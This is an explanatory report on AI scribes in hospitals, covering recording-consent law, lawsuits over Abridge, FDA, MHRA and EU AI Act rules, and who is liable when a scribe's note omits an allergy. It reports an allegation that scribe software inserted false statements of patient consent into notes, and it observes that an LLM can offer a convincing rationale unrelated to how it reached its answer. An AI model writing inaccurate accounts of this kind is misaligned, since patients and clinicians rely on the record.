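An earlier ruling against Google, in February 2025, set an even lower bar by holding that a vendor can be a third party under California law if it is able to use the data for its own benefit (Goodwin, 2025). Under that test, a vendor's promise not to train on recordings might not be enough to keep it from being a third party. Other claims have failed, including a wiretapping claim against a dental company and the supplier of its phone platform, which a federal court in Illinois dismissed in January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

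These were all early rulings, in which a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue. None concerned a hospital scribe. They still give hospitals a reason to read the contract's terms on model training before the first recording, since those terms could determine whether the vendor was allowed to receive the conversation.

Some software labels speakers using voiceprints, which are stored descriptions of people's voices. A separate Illinois law restricts how companies collect voiceprints, and the Otter court also let a claim under that law continue.

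#### Louisiana and Rhode Island

Some states now require clinicians to tell patients about a scribe, regardless of the state's recording laws. PYMNTS reports that Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording, and Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note. Both are one-party consent states, so these rules give patients information they might not otherwise get. However, a duty to tell patients about a recording is weaker than a duty to get their agreement.

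### Consent in an emergency department

Ruth is awake and can answer when her physician asks about the scribe at 5:40. But if a microphone picked up her remark about the blood thinner at triage, someone should have asked her at 5:00, when she had just come off an ambulance with a tight chest. A sign on the wall would have done little to inform her, since she was lying on a stretcher. The ambulance crew also spoke at triage, so the microphone could have recorded them too.

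An unconscious patient can't consent to treatment or recording. Staff may still treat the patient because waiting for consent could be fatal, but that reasoning doesn't easily extend to recording, since a physician can write the note without it. However, written records fall furthest behind events during resuscitation, so a recording might help the next team. If a department records for that reason, it should at least not use the recording for anything else until the patient or a representative can decide.

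Drunk, confused or delirious patients may be able to talk but not to weigh up whether to be recorded. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, an interview study of junior doctors on hospital wards, a participant raised the same problem about patients with dementia or acute delirium. Drunk patients sober up, so a physician can ask them later and delete the recording if they refuse. Distress is harder to deal with, because a patient waiting for pain relief may agree to whatever the prescriber suggests.

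People also come and go during a recording. Intensive-care clinicians in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* pointed out that consultants and relatives often arrive in the middle of a discussion, making it hard to ensure that everyone knows about the scribe. A light that stays on while the microphone is live would help people who missed the announcement. If Ruth's son arrives at six and objects, the physician can stop the recording, but the hospital still needs a rule for the audio it already has. Interpreters have to translate the question about consent as well as answer it for themselves.

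Police sometimes stand at the bedside, for example after a car crash. If the driver tells the physician that he had three drinks, an ordinary note might mention alcohol only briefly, while the recording preserves his exact words. US privacy law allows hospitals to give health information to police in response to a court order or warrant. A physician could reasonably switch the scribe off before asking the driver what he drank.

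The patient behind the next curtain has the least protection. The microphone may pick up that patient's name and diagnosis, but nobody thinks to ask for the patient's agreement. California's law might not help, because it excludes conversations that the speakers could reasonably expect to be overheard, and a hospital could argue that this covers any conversation behind a curtain. Better microphones and stricter filtering would reduce the problem. Sensitive conversations should take place in a room with a door, whether or not a scribe is in use.

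### Recording children's emergencies

*Who Is in the Room?*, the 2026 position paper on recording children's emergencies, bases its argument on existing research. De Masi and colleagues also drew on their separate work with clinicians and families in paediatric emergency care, but the paper itself had no participants and reports no findings of its own.

They argue that asking for consent once doesn't suit a recording with several uses. Video of a resuscitation may help staff document what they did, discuss it afterwards, train colleagues, measure the hospital's performance and develop software. Parents who agree to its use for documentation haven't agreed to its use for software development, and few could consider any of these uses while a team is trying to save their child.

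The paper therefore proposes that the hospital start the recording on its own authority and contact the family within 48 hours. An online form would explain each use of the recording and let the family allow or refuse it. Until the family answers, the most restrictive setting would apply. De Masi and colleagues admit this would be difficult to build, because hospital record systems don't reliably track where data came from or where it has gone.

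The proposal seems better suited to video for training than to a scribe. A scribe's draft may already have shaped the child's treatment before the family gets the form, and withdrawing consent can't undo that. Families may also need longer than 48 hours to answer if the child has died or is still in intensive care. The restrictive default matters most for these families, because it would protect the recording even if they hadn't answered.

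Research that the paper cites from neonatal units found that live video reassured some parents but risked leaving others anxious and feeling that they were losing control. Children may take a different view from their parents when they grow up. De Masi and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old who learns at eighteen that a company trained a commercial system on footage of their resuscitation. They want parents, specialists in children's ethics and, where appropriate, young people to help govern such recordings.

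No emergency department has yet tried the complete system. The paper recommends interviews at several hospitals and pilot tests of the consent form.

### Four lawsuits over Abridge

In each of the four cases, one or more patients want to sue on behalf of many others, which a court must first allow. The accounts below give the patients' claims, except where they describe a hospital's reply. None describes an emergency visit.

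Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego Superior Court in 2025. He says he learned that Sharp had recorded his July appointment only when he read his medical notes, which stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented. He says neither was true, and claims that Abridge's software inserted such statements automatically. According to de Marco, he also alleges that Abridge's employees could review the audio and that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 per patient, damages would exceed $500 million. He says the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording. ArcaMax reports that Sharp responded publicly that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities and that it can't comment on pending litigation.

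The claim about false entries could matter well beyond Sharp, because hospitals would normally rely on these entries as proof of consent. Stanford's emergency notes also include a statement that the patient knew about the recording. A sentence that software adds to every note doesn't show that anyone discussed the recording with the patient.

Three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in a federal court in California on 8 April 2026. They say they received no clear notice that an AI tool would record their appointments and send the conversations to outside systems. In the complaint, their law firm, Potter Handy, alleges only "upon information and belief" that the recordings may be used for purposes such as quality assurance and model improvement. Neither provider appears to have replied publicly.

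**Allegheny Health Network.** *Highmark Health Network Hit With Suit Over AI Recording Use* (Ferrarin, 2026) reported on 4 November that a patient had sued the network and its parent company, Highmark Health, in a Pennsylvania state court. The complaint accepts that patients heard about an AI tool. It alleges that nobody told them their conversations would go to Abridge, or that Abridge could keep them for commercial purposes, according to the National Law Review. The network doesn't appear to have responded publicly. An earlier article on the rollout described the recordings as made with patient consent (HLTH, 2025). Both accounts could be true, since a patient can agree to a recording without knowing where it goes. The court may have to decide how much a patient needs to know for consent to be valid.

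A mother using the name Jane Doe sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court in Ohio on 20 November 2026 over her two children's visits. She says that nobody mentioned Abridge before or during the visits and that this was hospital policy. She also alleges that Abridge kept recordings or transcripts and used data from visits to improve its commercial models, the National Law Review reports. WHIO-TV reports that the hospital's response is due by 14 December and that about a quarter of its providers were using Abridge by May 2025.

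The Dayton case may be harder to win than the California ones. Ohio requires only one party to a conversation to consent to recording, so the hospital can argue that its clinicians' consent was enough. Under both Ohio and federal law, one party's consent is not enough when someone records in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong, and the mother may have to rely on this exception. The Otter ruling gives her an argument that commercial reuse can fall under it, but a court in Ohio doesn't have to follow that ruling.

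### What patients hear, and how many refuse

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites a large evaluation at Kaiser in California in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused a scribe where standard signs or spoken explanations told them about it. Those were not specifically emergency patients. The figure also doesn't distinguish patients who were happy to be recorded from those who missed the sign or didn't want to annoy their doctor.

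Some Kaiser staff think patients feel pressure to agree. In the article that the Los Angeles Times carried, Marcucci-Morris says patients often hear that the tool reduces doctors' burnout and gives them more time with their families, which can make refusing feel selfish. Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser social worker, said that at her own appointment the doctor announced the recording without asking. When she refused, the doctor stopped it but seemed uncomfortable, and she later changed doctors. Kaiser says that its clinicians must get consent and that nobody is recorded without knowing. These individual accounts don't show how often patients feel pressured.

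There is little research on what patients want to know. The consent study, which covers outpatient clinics, is by its own account the first to examine how patients and clinicians experience these conversations, and it found that both had concerns about consent. It also cites work in which many clinicians were unsure what the rules required of them. One patient interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article feared that intimate conversations might reach an employer or relatives. Adriana Webb, a social worker in Los Angeles, said some of her patients with HIV don't even want the diagnosis in their chart. Emergency department staff hear equally private things from people who have overdosed or been assaulted.

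Alvarez says meaningful consent requires patients to know that they can decline and to understand how the hospital may store, share and use the recording. A physician could cover most of this in three sentences: "I'd like to record our conversation so that software can draft my notes. A company stores the recording for 14 days and can't use it for anything else. You can say no, and your care will be the same." That takes about 15 seconds, or five minutes over a shift of 20 patients, if no one asks questions. Stanford's researchers estimate that the scribe would probably save at most 24 minutes a shift, so the disclosure would use up at least a fifth of that time. The physician can say the second sentence only if the hospital has negotiated those terms.

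### When staff are the people being recorded

Recording laws mostly cover consent to the recording itself. They generally don't cover whether an employer may later use it to judge staff, so any limits have to come from hospital policy, employment contracts or union agreements. The guide on Mondaq lists staff training, quality control and liability concerns among the reasons a hospital might keep recordings. The same audio could show which physicians interrupt patients most, or which nurse forgot to ask about allergies.

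Kaiser staff describe pressure to use Abridge in the first place. Marcucci-Morris represents colleagues under investigation for late documentation, and she says managers often recommend the tool to them as a way to avoid further discipline. She calls this coercive. Kaiser presents the tool as support for doctors' well-being. If her account is right, the pressure also undermines one-party consent, because the clinician who consents may not feel free to refuse.

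Recording can affect care as well as morale. De Masi and colleagues cite research on trauma teams in which video review influenced decisions and made staff hold back their emotions. They also cite a survey in which about half of physicians opposed recording visits, partly for fear of lawsuits. They propose giving clinicians control of the footage so that teams can review it together. It would not be used to measure performance unless people agreed to that separately. Families would still have a way to see it, since clinicians' control could otherwise keep people from learning about poor care that harmed them.

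A complete ban on measuring individuals would also rule out useful coaching like Penda Health's in Kenya, which showed clinical officers how their responses to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. Such coaching depends on staff trusting that poor results won't be used to discipline them. A hospital can strengthen that trust by storing coaching data separately and barring managers from searching it.

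A hospital cannot promise staff that a recording will stay out of court. The Washington ruling in Raphael's case concerned a patient's right to her health information. It did not settle whether a patient suing over a missed heart attack could make the hospital hand over the audio as evidence, although the medical associations argued that such recordings should be protected. A hospital that expects a lawsuit generally has to stop deleting relevant evidence, even if it normally deletes recordings after 14 days. The recording might then help either side, by proving that the physician never asked about chest pain or that the patient denied having any.

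## Which rules apply, and who answers for a mistake?

The rules depend mainly on what a tool's maker intends it to do, so two products with the same microphone can fall under very different rules. In the US and Great Britain, a tool that only drafts notes is usually not regulated as a medical device, but one that warns of a stroke or sepsis is. When a mistake injures a patient, the clinician who signed the note is the easiest person to blame, but the hospital and the developer may also be liable. Courts have given little guidance on how to divide responsibility among them.

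| Tool | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a note for a clinician to check | Usually not a device | Not a device | Usually not high-risk |
| Suggests a diagnosis from the conversation | Depends on urgency and on whether the clinician can check the basis | Device | Usually high-risk |
| Warns of a time-critical emergency | Device | Device | Usually high-risk |

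### Four tests in US law

In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must pass all four of these tests:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
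3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, explains how it interprets these tests in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Unlike the statute, this guidance isn't binding. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, three weeks after the one it replaced.

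#### Drafting a note

A tool that only drafts Ruth's note makes no recommendation, so it hardly needs to pass the four tests. The same law separately excludes software for administrative support and for electronic patient records, as noted in slides from a March FDA briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). According to *Beyond human ears*, most AI scribes operate without specific FDA oversight for reasons like these.

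A scribe could lose this freedom by analysing how a patient sounds. At the March briefing, an FDA official said software that analyses a patient's voice to make recommendations about mental illness would probably fail the first two tests. So a scribe can write down what a man with a suspected stroke says, but it would probably count as a device if it also measured his slurred speech to diagnose the stroke.

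#### Suggesting a diagnosis

Suppose a second tool listens to Ruth and lists a heart attack, a clot in the lung and a strained muscle as possible diagnoses. A list like this can pass the third test, but a single diagnosis fails because the FDA treats one specific answer as a directive. But since January, the agency has said it won't enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single diagnosis if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the tool passes the other three tests.

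For the fourth test, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses, explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and describe the data and study results. The output should also point out missing information. Ruth's physician would need to see, for example, that the tool had her account of the pain but no troponin result. An LLM can pass if it lets the physician review this information. Its own explanation may not be enough, since an LLM can write a convincing rationale that has little to do with how it produced the answer. Links to Ruth's words and to the relevant guideline would help the physician check the answer.

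The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth test, even if it comes with a good explanation, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. In its examples, the agency won't enforce the device rules against a tool that recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain, but it will enforce them against one that does so for acute back pain after an injury.

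Ruth's chest pain is closer to the second example. The FDA also counts software as a device if it uses findings from a heart tracing and blood tests to identify a possible heart attack. A diagnostic tool that is exempt in a clinic could therefore be regulated at her bedside.

Being used in an emergency department doesn't automatically make a tool a device, though. The FDA's examples of exempt software include drug interaction warnings, provided they also pass the fourth test. A one-line warning about ibuprofen that quotes Ruth's remark about her blood thinner could qualify, because her physician has time to ask her about it before prescribing.

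#### Warning of an emergency

An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a medical device, even if it uses only ordinary information from the EHR. So is software that checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs that a patient is getting worse. The developer usually needs the FDA's permission before selling either one, although the requirements vary with the risk.

The boundary is still unclear because the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In one example, the FDA treats software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours as a device. But the official at the March briefing said not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the fourth test.

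Covington also reports that critics said the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions that weren't in the statute. A developer could make the same argument about urgency, which the four tests don't mention. The FDA could reasonably answer that a physician can't independently review something without time to read it.

### Why Britain changed its position on summaries

NHS England previously advised that a product that only transcribed speech was probably not a medical device, but that one using generative AI to summarise it probably was. This depended partly on how easily a user could verify the output. To join its national registry, suppliers had to register their products in at least Class I, the lowest-risk class of medical device. Few AI scribes on the market seem to have met that standard. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint, identified 118 products marketed as AI scribes.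 Nine claimed Class I status, and the researchers could confirm only six of those on the official register.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took a different position in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. It says that a scribe isn't a device if its only purpose is to summarise a conversation for a clinician to review. The same applies to software that drafts a discharge letter or suggests billing and diagnostic codes for conditions someone named aloud. The MHRA reasons that a record can help with a diagnosis without having diagnosis as its purpose.

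The Royal College of Physicians objected to the MHRA decision, calling it a departure from earlier NHS guidance (*RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*). NHS England updated its guidance on the same day, and its registry now requires device registration only where it applies, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*.

Suppliers can apply the new test more easily, but the old one was more closely tied to what causes harm. A summary that leaves out Ruth's blood thinner can hurt her whatever the scribe's maker intended, and the omission may be hard for her physician to notice. Scribes outside the device rules must still meet NHS clinical safety standards, which require both the supplier and the hospital to assess the risks.

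A supplier's advertising can also change a product's legal status. In one MHRA example, a scribe only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". That claim makes it a medical device, although an identical scribe without the claim isn't one, and a disclaimer elsewhere wouldn't change that. A scribe is also a device if it has a button offering "generated insights" with possible diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. An emergency alarm is a device because its purpose is to detect or monitor illness.

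If a scribe invents a diagnosis nobody mentioned, that mistake doesn't by itself give the product a medical purpose, but the MHRA expects the maker to design against such mistakes. Hospitals need to recheck a product's regulatory status when its features change. *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes an MHRA exercise on this problem that included TORTUS, the scribe from the Leeds pilot, which was then a self-declared Class I device.

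### The EU's high-risk rules and human oversight

An assistant can become high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and requires assessment by an independent body. EU device law usually requires such an assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the second and third tools in the table would normally be high-risk. A note-drafting tool with no medical purpose would not be high-risk under this first route.

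The second way is through the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes triage of emergency patients. A tool that proposes Ruth's triage level could therefore be high-risk even if it never suggests a diagnosis.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the law making this change took effect in July.

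Once the duties apply, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, guard against automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a nurse without the power to override an alarm wouldn't meet the standard.

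The Act doesn't specify how long a review should take or what share of errors it should catch, so a hospital would still need to test its oversight with planted errors.

Britain has no equivalent general law on AI. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA say that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. They also expect hospital boards to train staff and set clear lines of accountability. In the US, the fourth FDA test determines whether software is exempt, but it doesn't require clinicians to do a review. Any duty to review comes mostly from hospital policy, state rules and malpractice law.

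### The missing allergy

Suppose Ruth tells her physician that penicillin once made her throat swell. The transcript includes this, but the draft note leaves it out, and the physician signs the note after four hours. A month later, Ruth returns with pneumonia and is too confused to answer questions. Another physician finds no allergy in the earlier note or the EHR's allergy list and gives her amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Ruth has a severe allergic reaction and spends three days in intensive care.

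To win a negligence claim, she would generally have to show that someone owed her a duty of care and failed to act with reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. More than one person or organisation can be responsible for the same injury.

The first physician is in a weak position because they heard about the allergy, signed a note that omitted it, and knew that other clinicians might rely on the note. Negligence depends on what a reasonable physician would have done, so the signature alone doesn't prove it. But a court could easily expect a physician to check allergies, even after a long shift, because they are such a basic part of a medical history.

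The second physician's responsibility depends on what other information was available. If Ruth had been able to answer questions, failing to ask her about allergies might have been the more serious mistake. Because she was confused, relying on the record was more reasonable, though the physician might still have called her son or her pharmacy. A blank allergy list should also prompt more questions than one that says "no known allergies".

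The hospital may have to pay for its employees' negligence even if it made no mistake of its own. Many US emergency physicians work for outside groups, which can complicate such a claim. The hospital could also be negligent itself if it bought the scribe without testing it, ignored reports that it left out allergies or left no time for review. NHS England warns that an NHS trust may have a duty to the patient that it can't delegate. The trust might then have to pay if nobody can identify another liable party, or if the supplier has too little insurance. It could still take legal action against the supplier.

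The developer might be liable for careless design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn about known omissions. It would probably reply that it told clinicians to check every draft. Ruth's lawyer could answer that the developer knew some checks would fail. Similarly, the MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a safety risk and expects makers to improve the design first. That principle doesn't settle a negligence claim, but a court might find it persuasive.

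Ruth could also bring a product liability claim, which in some places doesn't require proof of carelessness. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

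All of these arguments depend on what evidence survives. If the transcript mentions penicillin but the draft doesn't, the scribe omitted it. If the draft mentioned it and the edit history shows that the physician deleted it, the developer has a strong defence. A hospital that deletes recordings and transcripts after 14 days would no longer have them when Ruth was injured a month later, and might be unable to show which happened.

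### What contracts can shift

A contract between the hospital and the developer can decide which of them ultimately pays, but it usually can't take away the rights of a patient who never signed it. Suppose a court sets Ruth's losses at $400,000 and finds the first physician 40% responsible, the hospital 35% and the developer 25%. If the hospital employs the physician, it would normally cover the physician's share as well as its own, a total of $300,000. The developer's share would be $100,000.

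Now suppose the contract limits what the developer owes the hospital to $60,000. In places where Ruth can collect the full amount from any one defendant, she might collect all of it from the hospital. The hospital could then recover only $60,000 from the developer and would be left paying $340,000. The limit wouldn't normally protect the developer if Ruth sued it directly.

The hospital can ask for a higher limit, proof of insurance, and a promise that the developer will cover claims caused by its software. The joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA also recommends contractual rights to audit the product and manage the supplier's updates to its AI model. Contracts should cover the hospital's own changes too. If the hospital had designed a note template without an allergy section, the developer could reasonably blame the template.

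Clinicians may know little about the terms they work under. O'Kane and colleagues cite a survey of general practitioners in which only 66% had read the terms and conditions of their scribe. Emergency physicians seldom negotiate these contracts, so they may have even less reason to read them.

### Has a court decided such a case?

No published judgment seems to have settled who pays when an AI scribe's error injures a patient. NHS England calls liability "largely uncharted" and cites no decided case. The lawsuits over Abridge concern consent to recording, and Ontario's auditor general examined mistakes that AI scribes made during procurement tests, so neither resolves who is liable for an injury.

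In 2012, an Alabama jury awarded $140 million over the death of Sharron Juno, a hospital patient whose discharge papers listed 80 units of insulin instead of 8. The hospital had outsourced the typing of its physicians' dictation. The case suggests that outsourcing the writing of a record won't necessarily protect a hospital from liability. However, people made that error, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat one made by AI.

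Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reported in August that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has begun a formal investigation, which may soon provide more evidence. The body investigates to improve safety and doesn't decide who is legally liable.

### Should the person who signs carry the responsibility?

There are good reasons to hold the signing clinician responsible. The clinician was in the room, has the training to recognise a dangerous mistake and is the last person who can correct the note before others use it. A clear rule also gives clinicians a reason to read drafts carefully and lets patients know who is accountable. If responsibility were spread too widely, each party could assume that another had checked the note.

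Review can also be effective. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, both professional transcriptionists and physicians checked those notes, so the study is better evidence for paying for a second reader than for relying on a physician's signature.

The opposing view is that the people who choose and design the system should share responsibility. O'Kane and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who take the blame for the AI's errors. The hospital decides how many patients each physician sees and how long they have to review notes, and it benefits from any time saved. The developer sees errors from many hospitals and can fix the software for all of them. The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons has called for changes to civil liability law to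 clarify who is accountable when AI contributes to harm, according to *Beyond human ears*.

The disagreement is largely about which errors a clinician can realistically catch. Ruth's physician can confirm her allergies in a few seconds, so it is fair to expect that check, but not to expect the physician to remember every important detail of a 2,000-word conversation after seeing several other patients. If a hospital's own tests show that its physicians miss half of the serious errors in drafts, the hospital can't reasonably treat the next missed error as one person's failure.

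The developer could have prevented Ruth's injury more reliably by having the software compare each draft with its transcript and list any allergy the draft left out. British suppliers can't easily blame regulation for the missing check, because the MHRA allows a scribe to prompt clinicians about missing data without being classed as a medical device.
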